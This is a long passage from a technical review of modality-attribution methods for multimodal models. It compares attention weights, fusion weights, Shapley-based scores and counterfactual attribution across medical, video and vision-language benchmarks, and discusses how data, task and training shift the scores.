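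A sink raises the attention mass of whichever modality contains it, so sinks can distort a modality score in either direction. Restrepo and colleagues exclude the start token, which removes the sink at the start of the text but not those in the image. An analyst could also exclude image sinks. Kang and colleagues do something close to this to pick out heads that focus on the image. They discard heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention, then calculate the fraction of each remaining head's image attention that falls on patches other than sinks.

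The attention on sinks can still be useful to the model. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other image patches. This slightly improved performance on most tests when they did it only in heads that focus on the image, but the model could no longer produce answers when they did it in every head. One plausible reason is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so when there is no useful information for a head to collect, its weights still have to go somewhere harmless.

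### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before most of these multimodal models existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights in a language model could often produce the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore don't explain it. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argued that the existence of another set of weights doesn't make the original set meaningless, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one.

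*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that attention weights can change without changing predictions. It concludes that attention shows where a model sends signals, not whether those signals determined the prediction. This leaves out Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention.

Suppose an attention head needs the information "yellow" to name the colour of a banana, and an image patch and a word both have value vectors that encode it. Moving all the attention weight from the patch to the word leaves the output unchanged but reduces the image's share of attention from 100% to 0%. A defender of attention as a measure of contribution could say that the 100% was still correct, because the model did get "yellow" from the patch. A critic could reply that the answer never depended on the patch, because the word was available.

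Attention weights do describe the route that information took in one run, as their defenders say. But a contribution score is usually meant to show what would change if a modality were missing, and for that purpose the critics have the better argument.

### Learned weights in fusion layers

Biomedical papers often report a single attention weight for each modality. Some networks turn each modality into one vector and learn how to weight these vectors when combining them. The combined vector is the sum of α × h over the modalities, where h is a modality's vector and α is its weight, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Many papers present these weights, which look like percentages, as each modality's importance. Because each modality has only one vector, there is no need to choose between totaling and averaging attention over its tokens, but the other problems with attention remain.

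*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) presents a network that estimates pain from video of a person's face, physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, and context such as age and clinical setting. The learned weights averaged 60.9% for visual features, 25.4% for physiological signals and 13.7% for context.

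The network calculates these weights after 12 transformer layers have mixed the modalities. By then, the vector labelled "context" may contain information from the video, and the other vectors may contain information from the context. The weights therefore apply to the mixed vectors, not to the original inputs.

Context has 13.7% of the weight, but adding it didn't improve accuracy on a dataset of people exposed to painful heat. The network was 74.6% accurate with video alone and 78.3% with video and physiological signals, whether or not it also had context. Context may still have changed individual predictions, so its true contribution isn't necessarily zero. El Othmani and Naouali describe the weights as a first-order signal and leave a comparison with Shapley values to future work.

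Weights are easier to interpret when a network applies them before the modalities mix. *Deciphering spatial domains from spatial multi-omics with SpatialGlue* (Long, Ang and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that combines different types of molecular measurement from the same slice of tissue. The network encodes each type separately, then learns how much weight to give each one at each small spot on the slice. In a mouse brain, RNA received more weight in the corpus callosum, a band of nerve fibres that the RNA data had separated clearly from its surroundings. Data on which stretches of DNA were accessible received more weight in the cortex, where they distinguished some of the layers and the RNA data didn't.

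This partial agreement makes the weights more believable. Long and colleagues expect some mismatches between the weights and the patterns in each type of data, because the network calculates the weights from its internal vectors, not the raw measurements. How much each modality adds also depends on the length of its vector. If RNA has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 1, while protein has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 5, RNA adds a vector of length 0.7 and protein adds one of length 1.5.

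Learned weights can also conflict with retraining, as they did for time series in Golovanevsky and colleagues' intensive-care study.

### The case for attention and a corrected version

The best argument for attention is that its scores are easy to obtain. The weights come from the same run that produces the answer, so a score takes almost no extra computation, even for a model that needs a lot of it to run. The method needs no reference input and never tests the model on a black image or a mismatched report. But the analyst needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

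There is also good evidence that attention affects what models do. Yin and colleagues increased attention to images in the middle-layer heads of LLaVA-1.5 that already attended to images the most. This improved results by about 3% on a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, and by about 7% on a broader test. But these results don't show that the size of an attention weight measures how much a token contributes to the answer.

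Attention can usefully supplement a removal test. Restrepo and colleagues tested six models on medical images and reports. Swapping in a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis reversed many correct answers, while swapping the image usually had little effect. As further evidence that the image has little influence, they present one example in which attention on the text varied from word to word of the answer, while attention on the image stayed about the same. The swaps are much stronger evidence, because steady attention can still pass on information that the answer needs.

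In September 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced VTRACE, a method that corrects several of these weaknesses. It scores the image and text tokens behind a model's written response in three stages:

1. For each token, subtract the average value vector of its modality from its own. Multiply the result by the attention weight, and measure how far it points in the same direction as the receiving token's total update. Set negative results to zero and average over layers.
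2. Add up all the routes by which a token could affect the response, including indirect ones through words the model generated earlier.
3. Rescale the image scores so that the totals for image and text match each modality's measured effect on the response.

The subtraction in the first stage removes whatever all image tokens have in common, such as a signal that only marks them as parts of an image. This helps identify the patches that matter, but it could also remove real evidence. For example, if every patch shows the same blue sky, "blue" is part of the average, so the subtraction removes it.

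The second stage deals with information that moves between tokens. In one example, a model's answer depended on a police officer's cap. Counting only direct effects ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the model's written reasoning ranked it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranked it second.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE against seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, mainly with the model Qwen3-VL-8B. They generated a response to each question and kept it fixed while they removed input tokens, from highest score to lowest, and measured how quickly the model's probability for that response fell. In a second test, they restored tokens in the same order and measured how quickly the probability recovered. A good ranking should produce a fast fall and a fast recovery.

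VTRACE did best on all six sets, whether the team ranked only image tokens or image and text tokens together. For the joint rankings, its average recovery score was 7.1% higher than that of the best alternative, and its average removal score was 18.0% lower (lower is better). It also did best on a smaller version of Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5, a model from another family.

The full method's recovery score for joint rankings was 0.610. In tests that left out one part at a time, the score fell to 0.602 without rescaling, 0.599 without subtracting each modality's average, and 0.470 without the indirect routes. Most of the advantage therefore comes from following information through the response.

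These tests check the order of the tokens, not whether the image's total share is right. VTRACE measures that share in its third stage, without using attention. Yuan and colleagues mask the image, the text and then both, and record how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. From these falls they calculate a group Shapley value for each modality. An analyst who wants only the image's share can therefore skip the attention weights.

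## How scores change with the data, the task and the training

A contribution score describes how a model behaves on particular data, so it can change even when the model and method stay the same. For example, *Which Modality Decides?* tested Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 skin cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a photo, a written description and five possible diagnoses. The team sorted the cases by description length and measured the average shares of the image, the text and their interaction.

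| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The method treats the whole photo as one player and the whole description as another, and its references are edited inputs that would change the model's answer. A longer description therefore adds no terms to the text's total, whereas it would if the team had added up scores for single words. Length could still affect the measurement because the editing tool changes the text sentence by sentence, and a longer description gives it more ways to change the answer through the text.

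The falling image share also doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the photos less. Suppose the photo moves the log-odds by 2 in every case, while the text moves them by 2 in cases with short descriptions and by 6 in cases with long ones. The image's share then falls from 50% to 25% although its effect is constant. The three groups also contain different cases, and no one tested what happens when the same case is given a longer description. The correlation between description length and text share was modest, at 0.36.

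Accuracy tests on a much larger set of the journal's cases support the same conclusion. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 945 cases with five options each. It was right 37% of the time with the image alone, 48% with the text alone and 63% with both. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 15 points for the image and 26 for the text.

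The results behind these averages differed widely between cases. Adding the text to the image didn't help the model when the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and adding the image to the text didn't help when the text was longest. The journal's readers, who were right 49% of the time, didn't do better on cases with longer texts, so those cases probably weren't just easier.

Buckley and colleagues also tested whether the model follows misleading text, using the 348 cases it had answered correctly from the image alone. Accuracy fell to 27% when they added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong diagnosis, and to 7% when they added an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease. Chance may explain a small part of the drop, because the model's answers sometimes varied between runs and the test included only cases it had previously got right. The results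 are still strong evidence that the model relies on text, because the added text contained no evidence for the correct diagnosis.

### The mix of questions

A dataset's average score also depends on which questions it contains. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, sorted multiple-choice questions about videos by the inputs that GPT-4 Turbo needed to answer them. The model answered each question with the video frames alone, the subtitles alone and both. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the modality importance scores are:

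- video = result with both − result with subtitles alone
- subtitles = result with both − result with video alone

These are leave-one-out effects for a single question, so each is −1, 0 or 1. Park and colleagues call a question complementary when the model is right only with both inputs, which makes both scores 1. When the model is right with both inputs and with either one alone, both scores are 0.

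| Dataset | Only subtitles are enough | Only video is enough | Either is enough | Both needed | Wrong with every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA (television series) | 22.0% | 33.9% | 35.1% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| LifeQA (everyday YouTube videos) | 19.9% | 33.6% | 36.3% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| AVQA (sounds that objects make) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 78.5% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

About 90% to 95% of the questions need only one modality or neither one in particular. This is surprising for AVQA, because its designers meant most of its questions to require both sound and pictures.

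The procedure may make complementary questions look rarer than they are. Park and colleagues split long clips into segments and counted an answer as correct if the model got it right from any segment, which gave the model several chances to guess correctly from the video. In AVQA, a written label such as "civil defense siren" replaced the sound, so the model didn't have to recognise it. The general finding still seems right, because a check with people gave a similar result. Four people each answered 197 TVQA questions, and none of the questions they all agreed on needed both modalities.

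The categories also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's visual ability. In the same check, the model failed to answer 11 questions whatever input it had, but people could answer eight of them from the video.

Park and colleagues then swapped subtitles or videos between TVQA questions for four other models. On questions where only the subtitles were enough, swapping the subtitles lowered accuracy by an average of 51.7 points and swapping the videos lowered it by 1.7. On questions where only the video was enough, swapping the subtitles lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and swapping the videos lowered it by 19.0.

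A different mix of questions can therefore reverse the ranking of a model's modalities. FrozenBiLM, one of the four models, lost 64.2 points of accuracy on the subtitle questions when the subtitles were swapped, and 33.9 points on the video questions when the videos were swapped. Swapping the other modality changed its accuracy by less than 2 points on either type of question. On a test with 80% subtitle questions and 20% video questions, it would lose about 52 points from swapped subtitles and 6 from swapped videos. With the proportions reversed, it would lose about 14 points from swapped subtitles and 27 from swapped videos.

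The scores also depend on what the model has to predict. In the 2022 hospital framework from the first section, the type of data that received the most credit changed with the task.

### Changing only the answer options

A test designer can change how much a model needs the video by changing only the wrong answer options. Pollard and Wray either replaced all the wrong options with options from another question, or kept them and added between 5 and 20 more from other questions. The table shows results for VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema (the first-person videos from earlier) and LVBench (whose videos last about an hour).

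| Answer options | EgoSchema accuracy | Loss when video is hidden | LVBench accuracy | Loss when video is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 26 points | 48% | 20 points |
| Wrong options replaced | 100% | 40 points | 95% | 3 points |
| 5 wrong options added | 74% | 58 points | 30% | 3 points |
| 10 wrong options added | 68% | 40 points | 40% | 15 points |
| 20 wrong options added | 74% | 48 points | 45% | 18 points |

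As the number of added options increased from 5 to 20, the shares of the video and the question rose and the share of the answer options fell. Pollard and Wray conclude that adding options makes models depend more on the video. But they calculated these shares from the average score per frame or word. Adding many words that hardly affect the prediction lowers the average for the answer options, so their share can fall even if the model uses the video as before.

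The accuracy tests avoid this problem, and they support the conclusion for EgoSchema. Part of the larger loss there comes from guessing, because a model without the video is less likely to guess correctly among 15 options than among five. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, this effect alone would raise the loss from 26 points to about 30, but the measured loss was 40.

On LVBench, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score less after answer options were added than before. The question may have helped the model rule out the new options, since hiding the question lowered its score by 18 points with ten options added, compared with 8 originally. For other models on LVBench, hiding the video lowered scores more when options were added. Each dataset had only 50 or 60 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

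### One model at two sites

Hospitals have different scanners, patients and record-keeping, so the same model can earn different scores at two of them.

Noise in the data is one reason scores change. *Which Modality Decides?* describes a test in which the team gradually blanked out X-rays or hid parts of the reports. The damaged modality's share fell towards 0% and the intact one's rose. A fully blanked image has to score 0%, because the input is the same whether the method marks the image as present or absent. But the decline before that point suggests that the same model could have a lower image share at a hospital with poorer scans.

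The mix of patients also affects the score when the reference comes from other patients. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a scan is positive and 0 if it is negative. In a general hospital where half of all scans are positive, the average output is 0.5, so a positive scan gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In a specialist clinic where 95% are positive, the average is 0.95, so the same scan gets only 0.05.

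Under conditional replacement, the scores depend on how strongly the modalities are correlated. In the earlier example, a scan and a blood test agreed in 90% of patients, and the blood test got 40% of the credit although the model didn't use it. At a hospital where the two agree in only 70% of patients, the blood test would get 20%. Marginal replacement would give it 0% in both cases.

Missing data can cause larger problems, because doctors order tests based on a patient's condition. If patients with mild disease rarely get a scan, a model can learn that "no scan" means mild disease. At a hospital that can't afford many scans, a missing scan is not a reliable sign of mild disease.

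In *MultiModN*, Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023) simulated this with records from 921 hospital patients and a network that predicts whether the heart is enlarged. In the training data, they deleted one modality for patients in one of the two diagnostic groups, at rates of up to 80%. In the test data, they deleted it for patients in the other group. A standard network that fills gaps with neutral values fell to an AUROC of 0.385, worse than guessing, while a network that skips missing modalities lost only about 10%. The experiment measured accuracy, not contribution, but if a network has learned to use gaps, a test that nobody performed could also receive a large share of the contribution, which is the phantom attribution described earlier.

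A mark that identifies the hospital can reverse which modality has the larger share. In another experiment, *Which Modality Decides?* trained a classifier on chest X-rays and reports after adding a hospital's mark to 6% of the images as a sign of the "abnormal" label. On X-rays without the mark, the image's share averaged 18.8% and the text's 71.7%. On X-rays where the classifier followed the mark, the image's share averaged 77.7% and the text's 15.7%. Each average covers at most ten cases, but the difference is very large.

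*Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, two collections of online misinformation. Fakeddit contains Reddit posts, and MMFakeBench includes AI-generated images and text. For 300 examples from each collection, the team asked people whether the image dominated, the text dominated or the two were balanced. Three automatic methods then labelled the same examples. The table shows how many examples each method labelled as image-dominated.

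| | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 15% | 13% |
| Shapley values | 4% | 42% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 13% | 4% |
| Estimated causal effects | 33% | 8% |

People found almost no difference between the two sources. The Shapley method found about ten times as many image-dominated examples in MMFakeBench as in the other source, while the causal method found a quarter as many.

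The Shapley formula helps to explain this result. With two modalities, the difference between their Shapley values is v(image) − v(text), and Lin and colleagues calculated these two scores with separate image and text networks. An example therefore counts as image-dominated whenever the image network is right and the text network is wrong. The percentage of image-dominated examples can be higher on one dataset because the image network works better there, regardless of how a model that combines both modalities behaves. People agreed with only 11% of the method's image-dominated labels on MMFakeBench. Replacing the text network raised the method's overall agreement with people on that dataset from 49% to 62%, while replacing the image network lowered it to 41%.

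Two sites may also record different labels as correct. Sim and colleagues describe a study in which some radiologists labelled X-ray images and others labelled the matching reports. The labels disagreed significantly, partly because the radiologists reading the reports had access to the patient's history. Relying on text helps a model more when its training labels come from reports than when they come from images.

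### How training sets reliance

Training can change how much a model relies on each modality, even when the data stay the same. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that a network learns the easiest modality first and then makes little progress on the others. Pollard and Wray quote a 2022 theoretical paper by Huang and colleagues that describes this as competition between modalities.

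For example, suppose a network adds a text score and an image score to produce a logit, and the correct answer is "yes". With the standard training loss, the size of the image encoder's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of "yes". At the start of training, p is 0.5, so 1 − p is also 0.5. Once the text score alone has raised the logit to 3, p is 0.95 and 1 − p is 0.05. The image encoder then learns ten times more slowly from this example, even if the image contains the same evidence as the text.

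The chest X-ray system from the first section fits this explanation, because joint training seems to have left much of the image information unused.

Chance can also decide which modality a network uses. Suppose two modalities always contain the same number, and a linear model has to output that number. Any two weights that add up to 1 will work. Training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, the final weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. The first modality's share is therefore 70% in one run and 30% in the other, although the two models make identical predictions. Real networks are more complicated, but the example is a good reason to train several copies before attributing a score to the design or the dataset.

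Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a specific task, can also change the scores. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VizWiz, a set of questions about photos, updating different layers in each version. They then calculated the Modality Dominance Index, the per-token comparison of attention described in the previous section.

| Layers changed | Dominance index | Accuracy |
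|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 81.7 | 28.2% |
| Feed-forward layers | 91.2 | 33.4% |
| Projection layers | 125.4 | 43.5% |

The most accurate version also had the highest index, so a high index is not good evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse at using photos. On another dataset, ScienceQA, this model's index stayed between 192 and 198 regardless of the choice of layers.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the VizWiz photos with random noise and counted how many answers stayed the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, 62.1% did. The figure was 29.6% for a version with an extra component that mixes some image information into the text tokens, and some text information into the image tokens, before the language model processes them. Kim and colleagues interpret the lower figure as less reliance on language.

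That version's output depends more on the image input, but it may not use photos better. The percentage of unchanged answers also fell on questions that people could answer without the photo, from 69.3% to 37.0%. A model that used photos only when they were relevant would keep most of those answers. The noise may also have damaged the text tokens, because the extra component mixes them with the image tokens.

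### Telling a change in reliance from a change in the measurement

A score may change because of the way the analyst calculated it. For example, a longer text can have a larger pooled share even if the model ignores the extra words, because the small estimation errors discussed earlier add up.

Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, as Pollard and Wray's results for LLaVA-Video show. The answer options contain 109 words on average in EgoSchema and 15 in MVBench, another dataset of questions about videos. Their share is 70% in EgoSchema and 52% in MVBench if the analyst adds up the absolute scores, but 48% and 64% if the analyst averages them. So we can't tell from these figures whether LLaVA-Video relies more on the answer options in one dataset than in the other. The analyst could compare the datasets better by treating all the options as a single player, or by hiding them and recording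 the change in output.

Comparisons between sites need a shared reference. In the scan example, the credit for a positive scan fell from 0.5 to 0.05 only because the reference came from the clinic's own patients. With one group of reference patients for both sites, the credit would be the same. An analyst may still want to use each site's own reference to learn how a patient differs from others there, but this doesn't show whether the model behaves differently between sites.

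If both the model and the data have changed, the analyst can test each model on each dataset. Suppose a hospital retrains its model on this year's records and the image's share falls from 40% to 20%. If the image's share is also 20% when last year's model runs on this year's records, the new data are enough to explain the fall. If the share is 20% when the new model runs on last year's records, retraining is enough. Both may be true, in which case the two effects overlap.

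Changes in the examples are easier to interpret when the analyst makes them deliberately. For the skin cases, the analyst could shorten each long description one sentence at a time, keep the photo and the reference fixed, and record v(nothing), v(image), v(text) and v(both) at every step. If only v(text) and v(both) fell, and by the same amount, the photo's effect would be unchanged and its share would rise only because the text had less effect. If v(both) − v(text) grew, the model would be relying more on the photo as the text became less informative. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short descriptions would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

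## Several methods applied to the same model

Published studies disagree on whether LXMERT, the 2019 image-and-text model from the first section, relies more on text or on images. The studies used different attribution methods, but they also used different tasks, outputs and versions of the model, so the methods may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

### The dispute over LXMERT

In 2021, *Perceptual Score* found that LXMERT's accuracy depended more on text than on images. The model answered 69.0% of questions about photos correctly. Swapping the photos between examples lowered its accuracy by 32.5 points, and swapping the questions lowered it by 41.6.

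Frank and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, after finding that a missing image affected word prediction more than a missing caption affected object prediction. Of the five models they tested, LXMERT was the least affected by a missing caption. They also mention an earlier study of attention weights by Cao and colleagues, which found that text dominated in LXMERT.

Parcalabescu and Frank then scored LXMERT with MM-SHAP, which adds up the absolute Shapley values of words and image patches separately. They agreed with Frank and colleagues because text's share averaged 41.9% on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each photo with a correct caption and one with a wrong word or phrase. But their results on other tasks are very different.

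The table compares MM-SHAP's shares with two calculated from accuracy tests. Each of those two is the accuracy drop for questions divided by the sum of the drops for questions and photos. They are only a rough comparison, because the drops for questions and photos can count the same points of accuracy twice. The deletion figures come from Parcalabescu and Frank, who report 72.5% accuracy with both inputs, 31% without the photo and 8% without the question.

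| Measurement | Task | Text's share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by swapping | Questions about photos (VQA) | 56% |
| Accuracy lost by deleting | Questions about photos (VQA) | 61% |
| MM-SHAP | Questions about photos (VQA) | 51.5% |
| MM-SHAP | Questions about photos (GQA) | 57.8% |
| MM-SHAP | Judging captions that match a photo (COCO) | 35.5% |
| MM-SHAP | Judging captions from other photos (COCO) | 62.8% |
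| MM-SHAP | Judging correct captions (VALSE) | 41.9% |

When LXMERT answers questions, text contributes as much as the image or slightly more by every method, including MM-SHAP. When the model judges whether a caption fits a photo, the image contributes more if the caption does fit. If the caption belongs to another photo, text's share rises by 27 points, far more than the gap between the methods on VQA. With equal numbers of matching and mismatched COCO captions, text's share would average 49%. So Parcalabescu and Frank's 41.9% doesn't contradict the finding in *Perceptual Score*, because the two figures describe different tasks.

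Even on VQA, text's lead in the swapping test depends on the type of question. For yes/no and number questions, the drops from swapping the question and swapping the photo differ by less than 2 points. For all other questions, swapping the question lowers the score by 57.4 points and swapping the photo lowers it by 44.1. Part of this gap comes from the task, as described in the section on behavioural tests.

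The studies also used different weights. Parcalabescu and Frank used a version of LXMERT trained for each task, and they suggest that training on questions increases the influence of text. Frank and colleagues used one initialized from BERT's weights and trained only on captioned images from the web, whereas the released version was also trained on the VQA and GQA questions. The two studies from 2021 therefore tested the same architecture with different weights.

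Frank and colleagues' two tests also measure different outputs, and this difference matters most. The models predict a missing word in one test and an object in the other. To compare the influence of text and images on one prediction, Frank and colleagues would have had to also hide the rest of the caption while the model predicted a missing word. Hiding only the image made the five models at most 25% worse, so they probably relied heavily on the remaining words. The result shows that images help with words more than words help with objects, but not that LXMERT relies on images more than on text for either prediction. Frank and colleagues also suggest a reason specific to LXMERT, which processes the image in five separate layers before any text reaches it. Those layers may be enough to recognise an object without a caption.

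Differences in task, output and weights therefore seem to explain most of the disagreement. A proper test would apply the methods to the same weights, examples and output, which the three studies don't do.

### How counterfactual attribution works

*Which Modality Decides?* comes closer, by applying eight methods to classifiers built so that one modality determines the correct answer. One of the eight is the team's own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). Its references are counterfactuals, or edited inputs that change the classifier's answer. It has four steps:

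1. One generative model proposes changes to the image, and another proposes replacement lines or sentences for the text. The search favours changes that make the classifier's original answer less likely.
2. Keep an edited image and text if together they change the answer, and if the new answer survives when the image model adds a little noise to the edited image and removes it again.
3. Run the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Record the log-odds of the original answer against all the others, and average over the edited pairs.
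4. Calculate the solo effect of the image, the solo effect of the text and the interaction. Drop the minus signs and divide each by the total.

If the search finds no edit that changes the answer, the method uses the edit that lowers the log-odds most and flags the case. CMA needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU.

With two modalities, the fourth step uses the same formula as InterSHAP, so the two methods differ only in the output they score and the reference they use.

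### Classifiers that depend on one modality

For the main test, the team paired pictures of handwritten digits with short text records containing a number. The digit and the number were independent. The team trained one classifier to identify the digit in the picture, with 95.4% accuracy, and another to identify the number in the text, with 100% accuracy. Both used the vision-language model Gemma 3 with a small trained network on top.

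The team ran each method on 100 inputs per classifier. A hit means the method assigned the larger contribution to the modality that contained the answer.

| Method | Image share, image-reliant classifier | Hits | Image share, text-reliant classifier | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 97.0% |
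| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 30.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 26.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |
| SHAPE | 10.0% | not applicable | 4.2% | not applicable |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features by fitting a linear model to many model runs with random features missing. EAGLE searches for the parts of an input that are sufficient or necessary for an output. SHAPE, the accuracy-based Shapley method from an earlier section, computes its scores over a whole dataset, so it has no hit rate for individual inputs.

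A high hit rate on one classifier is weak evidence that a method works. MM-SHAP correctly selected text for 97% of inputs to the text-reliant classifier, but it also selected text for 72% of inputs to the image-reliant one. Its average hit rate over the two classifiers is 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Input times gradient averages 53%, KernelSHAP 70%, MultiViz 79% and EAGLE 81%.

The first five methods all give the image a smaller share when the text contains the answer, but the change is too small for a single share to be read as the image's actual contribution. Suppose that part of each method's total follows the modality that determines the label, and the rest is the same for both classifiers. The difference between the two image shares then equals the fraction of the total that follows the determining modality. This fraction is 7% for input times gradient, 10% for MM-SHAP, 12%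 for KernelSHAP, and 25% for both EAGLE and MultiViz, compared with 83% for CMA and 89% for InterSHAP. The real totals may not split so neatly, but the calculation gives an idea of how much of each score is unrelated to which modality matters.

The paper doesn't test what causes the rest, so these explanations are inferences. The most likely cause is pooling. CMA and InterSHAP treat each modality as a single player, while KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP score many small pieces, whose errors add up when the absolute scores are summed. Hiding ordinary words in a record may also disturb a language model, even if those words don't contain the answer. For input times gradient, the image probably dominates both times because it supplies more values or larger ones.

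The choice of reference seems to matter less in this test. CMA's edited inputs and InterSHAP's simpler replacements led to nearly the same shares, although CMA needs two generative models and a search. But KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP lean toward different modalities even though both estimate Shapley values, so at least one of the differences in their pieces, references or sampling must matter. The comparison changes several of these choices at once, so it can't separate their effects.

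SHAPE produced the strangest result. On the image-reliant classifier, it attributed 10.0% to the image, 2.2% to the text and 87.8% to their interaction, though the text contains no information about the digit. On the text-reliant classifier, it attributed 91.6% to the text and only 4.2% to the interaction.

SHAPE's reference, a block of zeros, probably explains the difference. If SHAPE's shares divide up the accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, the image-reliant classifier was right only about 19% of the time with the picture alone. The classifier may need some normal text to work, whatever number the text contains. It would then be accurate only when both inputs are present, which the formula counts as interaction. If text from another record replaced the zeros, the classifier should remain about 95% accurate and most of the interaction should disappear. SHAPE's figure would still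 be a useful warning for anyone planning to run this classifier with the text field empty.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The test is easy for any method that treats each modality as a single player. If a classifier's output depends only on the image, then v(both) equals v(image) and v(text) equals v(nothing). The image's share is therefore 100% with any reference image that changes the output. Overlap and interaction, which cause most of the difficulties in earlier sections, do not affect the result.

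The design also establishes which modality should rank first, but not its exact share. Although the record contains no information about the digit, it can still shift the classifier's log-odds a little. CMA's 87.7% may therefore be as accurate as InterSHAP's 91.2%, or more accurate.

The team tested its own method, CMA, on cases it had designed. These cases suit CMA well, because it searches for edits that change the answer, and only edits to one modality can readily do that in these cases. The other methods might have done better with other settings. InterSHAP's success is stronger evidence than CMA's in this respect, because a different team developed InterSHAP.

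A second set of tests used planted shortcuts. A small corner mark in some digit pictures indicated the digit 0, and a line naming a site in some records gave away the answer. Each clue appeared in 2% of the inputs. The team also used the chest X-rays with a hospital's mark described in the previous section. It then used AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well each method's scores for shortcut cases could be distinguished from its usual scores.

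| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| Input times gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |

CMA's edits also show where the shortcut is, which is an advantage over InterSHAP. On the X-rays, the edited area overlapped the hospital's mark by 84%, compared with 15% for the best alternative. However, each group had at most 15 inputs, and CMA could miss a shortcut that appears in many training examples because it would look typical.

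### Other ways to check a score

Another check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and calculates the scores again. If every example's scores stay nearly the same, they can't reflect what the network learned. Passing is only weak evidence that the scores are correct, because a score can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing can also be misleading when the scores are for whole modalities. A trained network and a random one might both have a 50% image share for unrelated reasons, so an analyst should compare the scores of individual examples as well as the averages. The two digit classifiers are a stricter check because the correct ranking reverses between them, in addition to the weights changing.

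Corruption tests damage one modality step by step and track its share. CMA's share for the damaged modality fell to zero, but as the previous section explained, it has to reach zero at the last step, even for an untrained network. *Which Modality Decides?* acknowledges this and treats the trend as a sign of sensitivity to damage, not as proof that the shares are right.

A corruption test is more informative if the analyst predicts the result beforehand. Amit and colleagues found that the image noise described earlier slightly raised the image's share. They also damaged the text. Shuffling the words raised the text's share from 57% to 61%, while replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered it to 52%. (The paper's discussion describes the filler as increasing reliance on text, but its table lists a decrease.) A model might depend more on a damaged input that confuses it, or less on one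 that has become useless, so without a prediction either result could count as a success and neither would show that the method is wrong.

Synthetic data give the analyst more control. In the artificial-data test from *Perceptual Score*, described earlier, the label depended on the product of two hidden numbers, a and b. The team also added a third independent modality, c, and made it increasingly important. The paper's printed rule for the label omits c, but the results make sense only if the rule includes it. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when the team swapped each modality between examples.

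| Model | Influence of c | Accuracy | Loss from a | Loss from b | Loss from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 48% | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | Highest | 82% | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Neural network | None | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Neural network | Highest | 97% | 22 | 22 | 33 |

This is a good check because the right pattern is known for both models. Logistic regression can't multiply a by b, so it should rely only on c, and it does. The neural network can use all three. The experiment provides little evidence about overlapping modalities, though, because a, b and c were independent, so swapping them never created an unrealistic combination.

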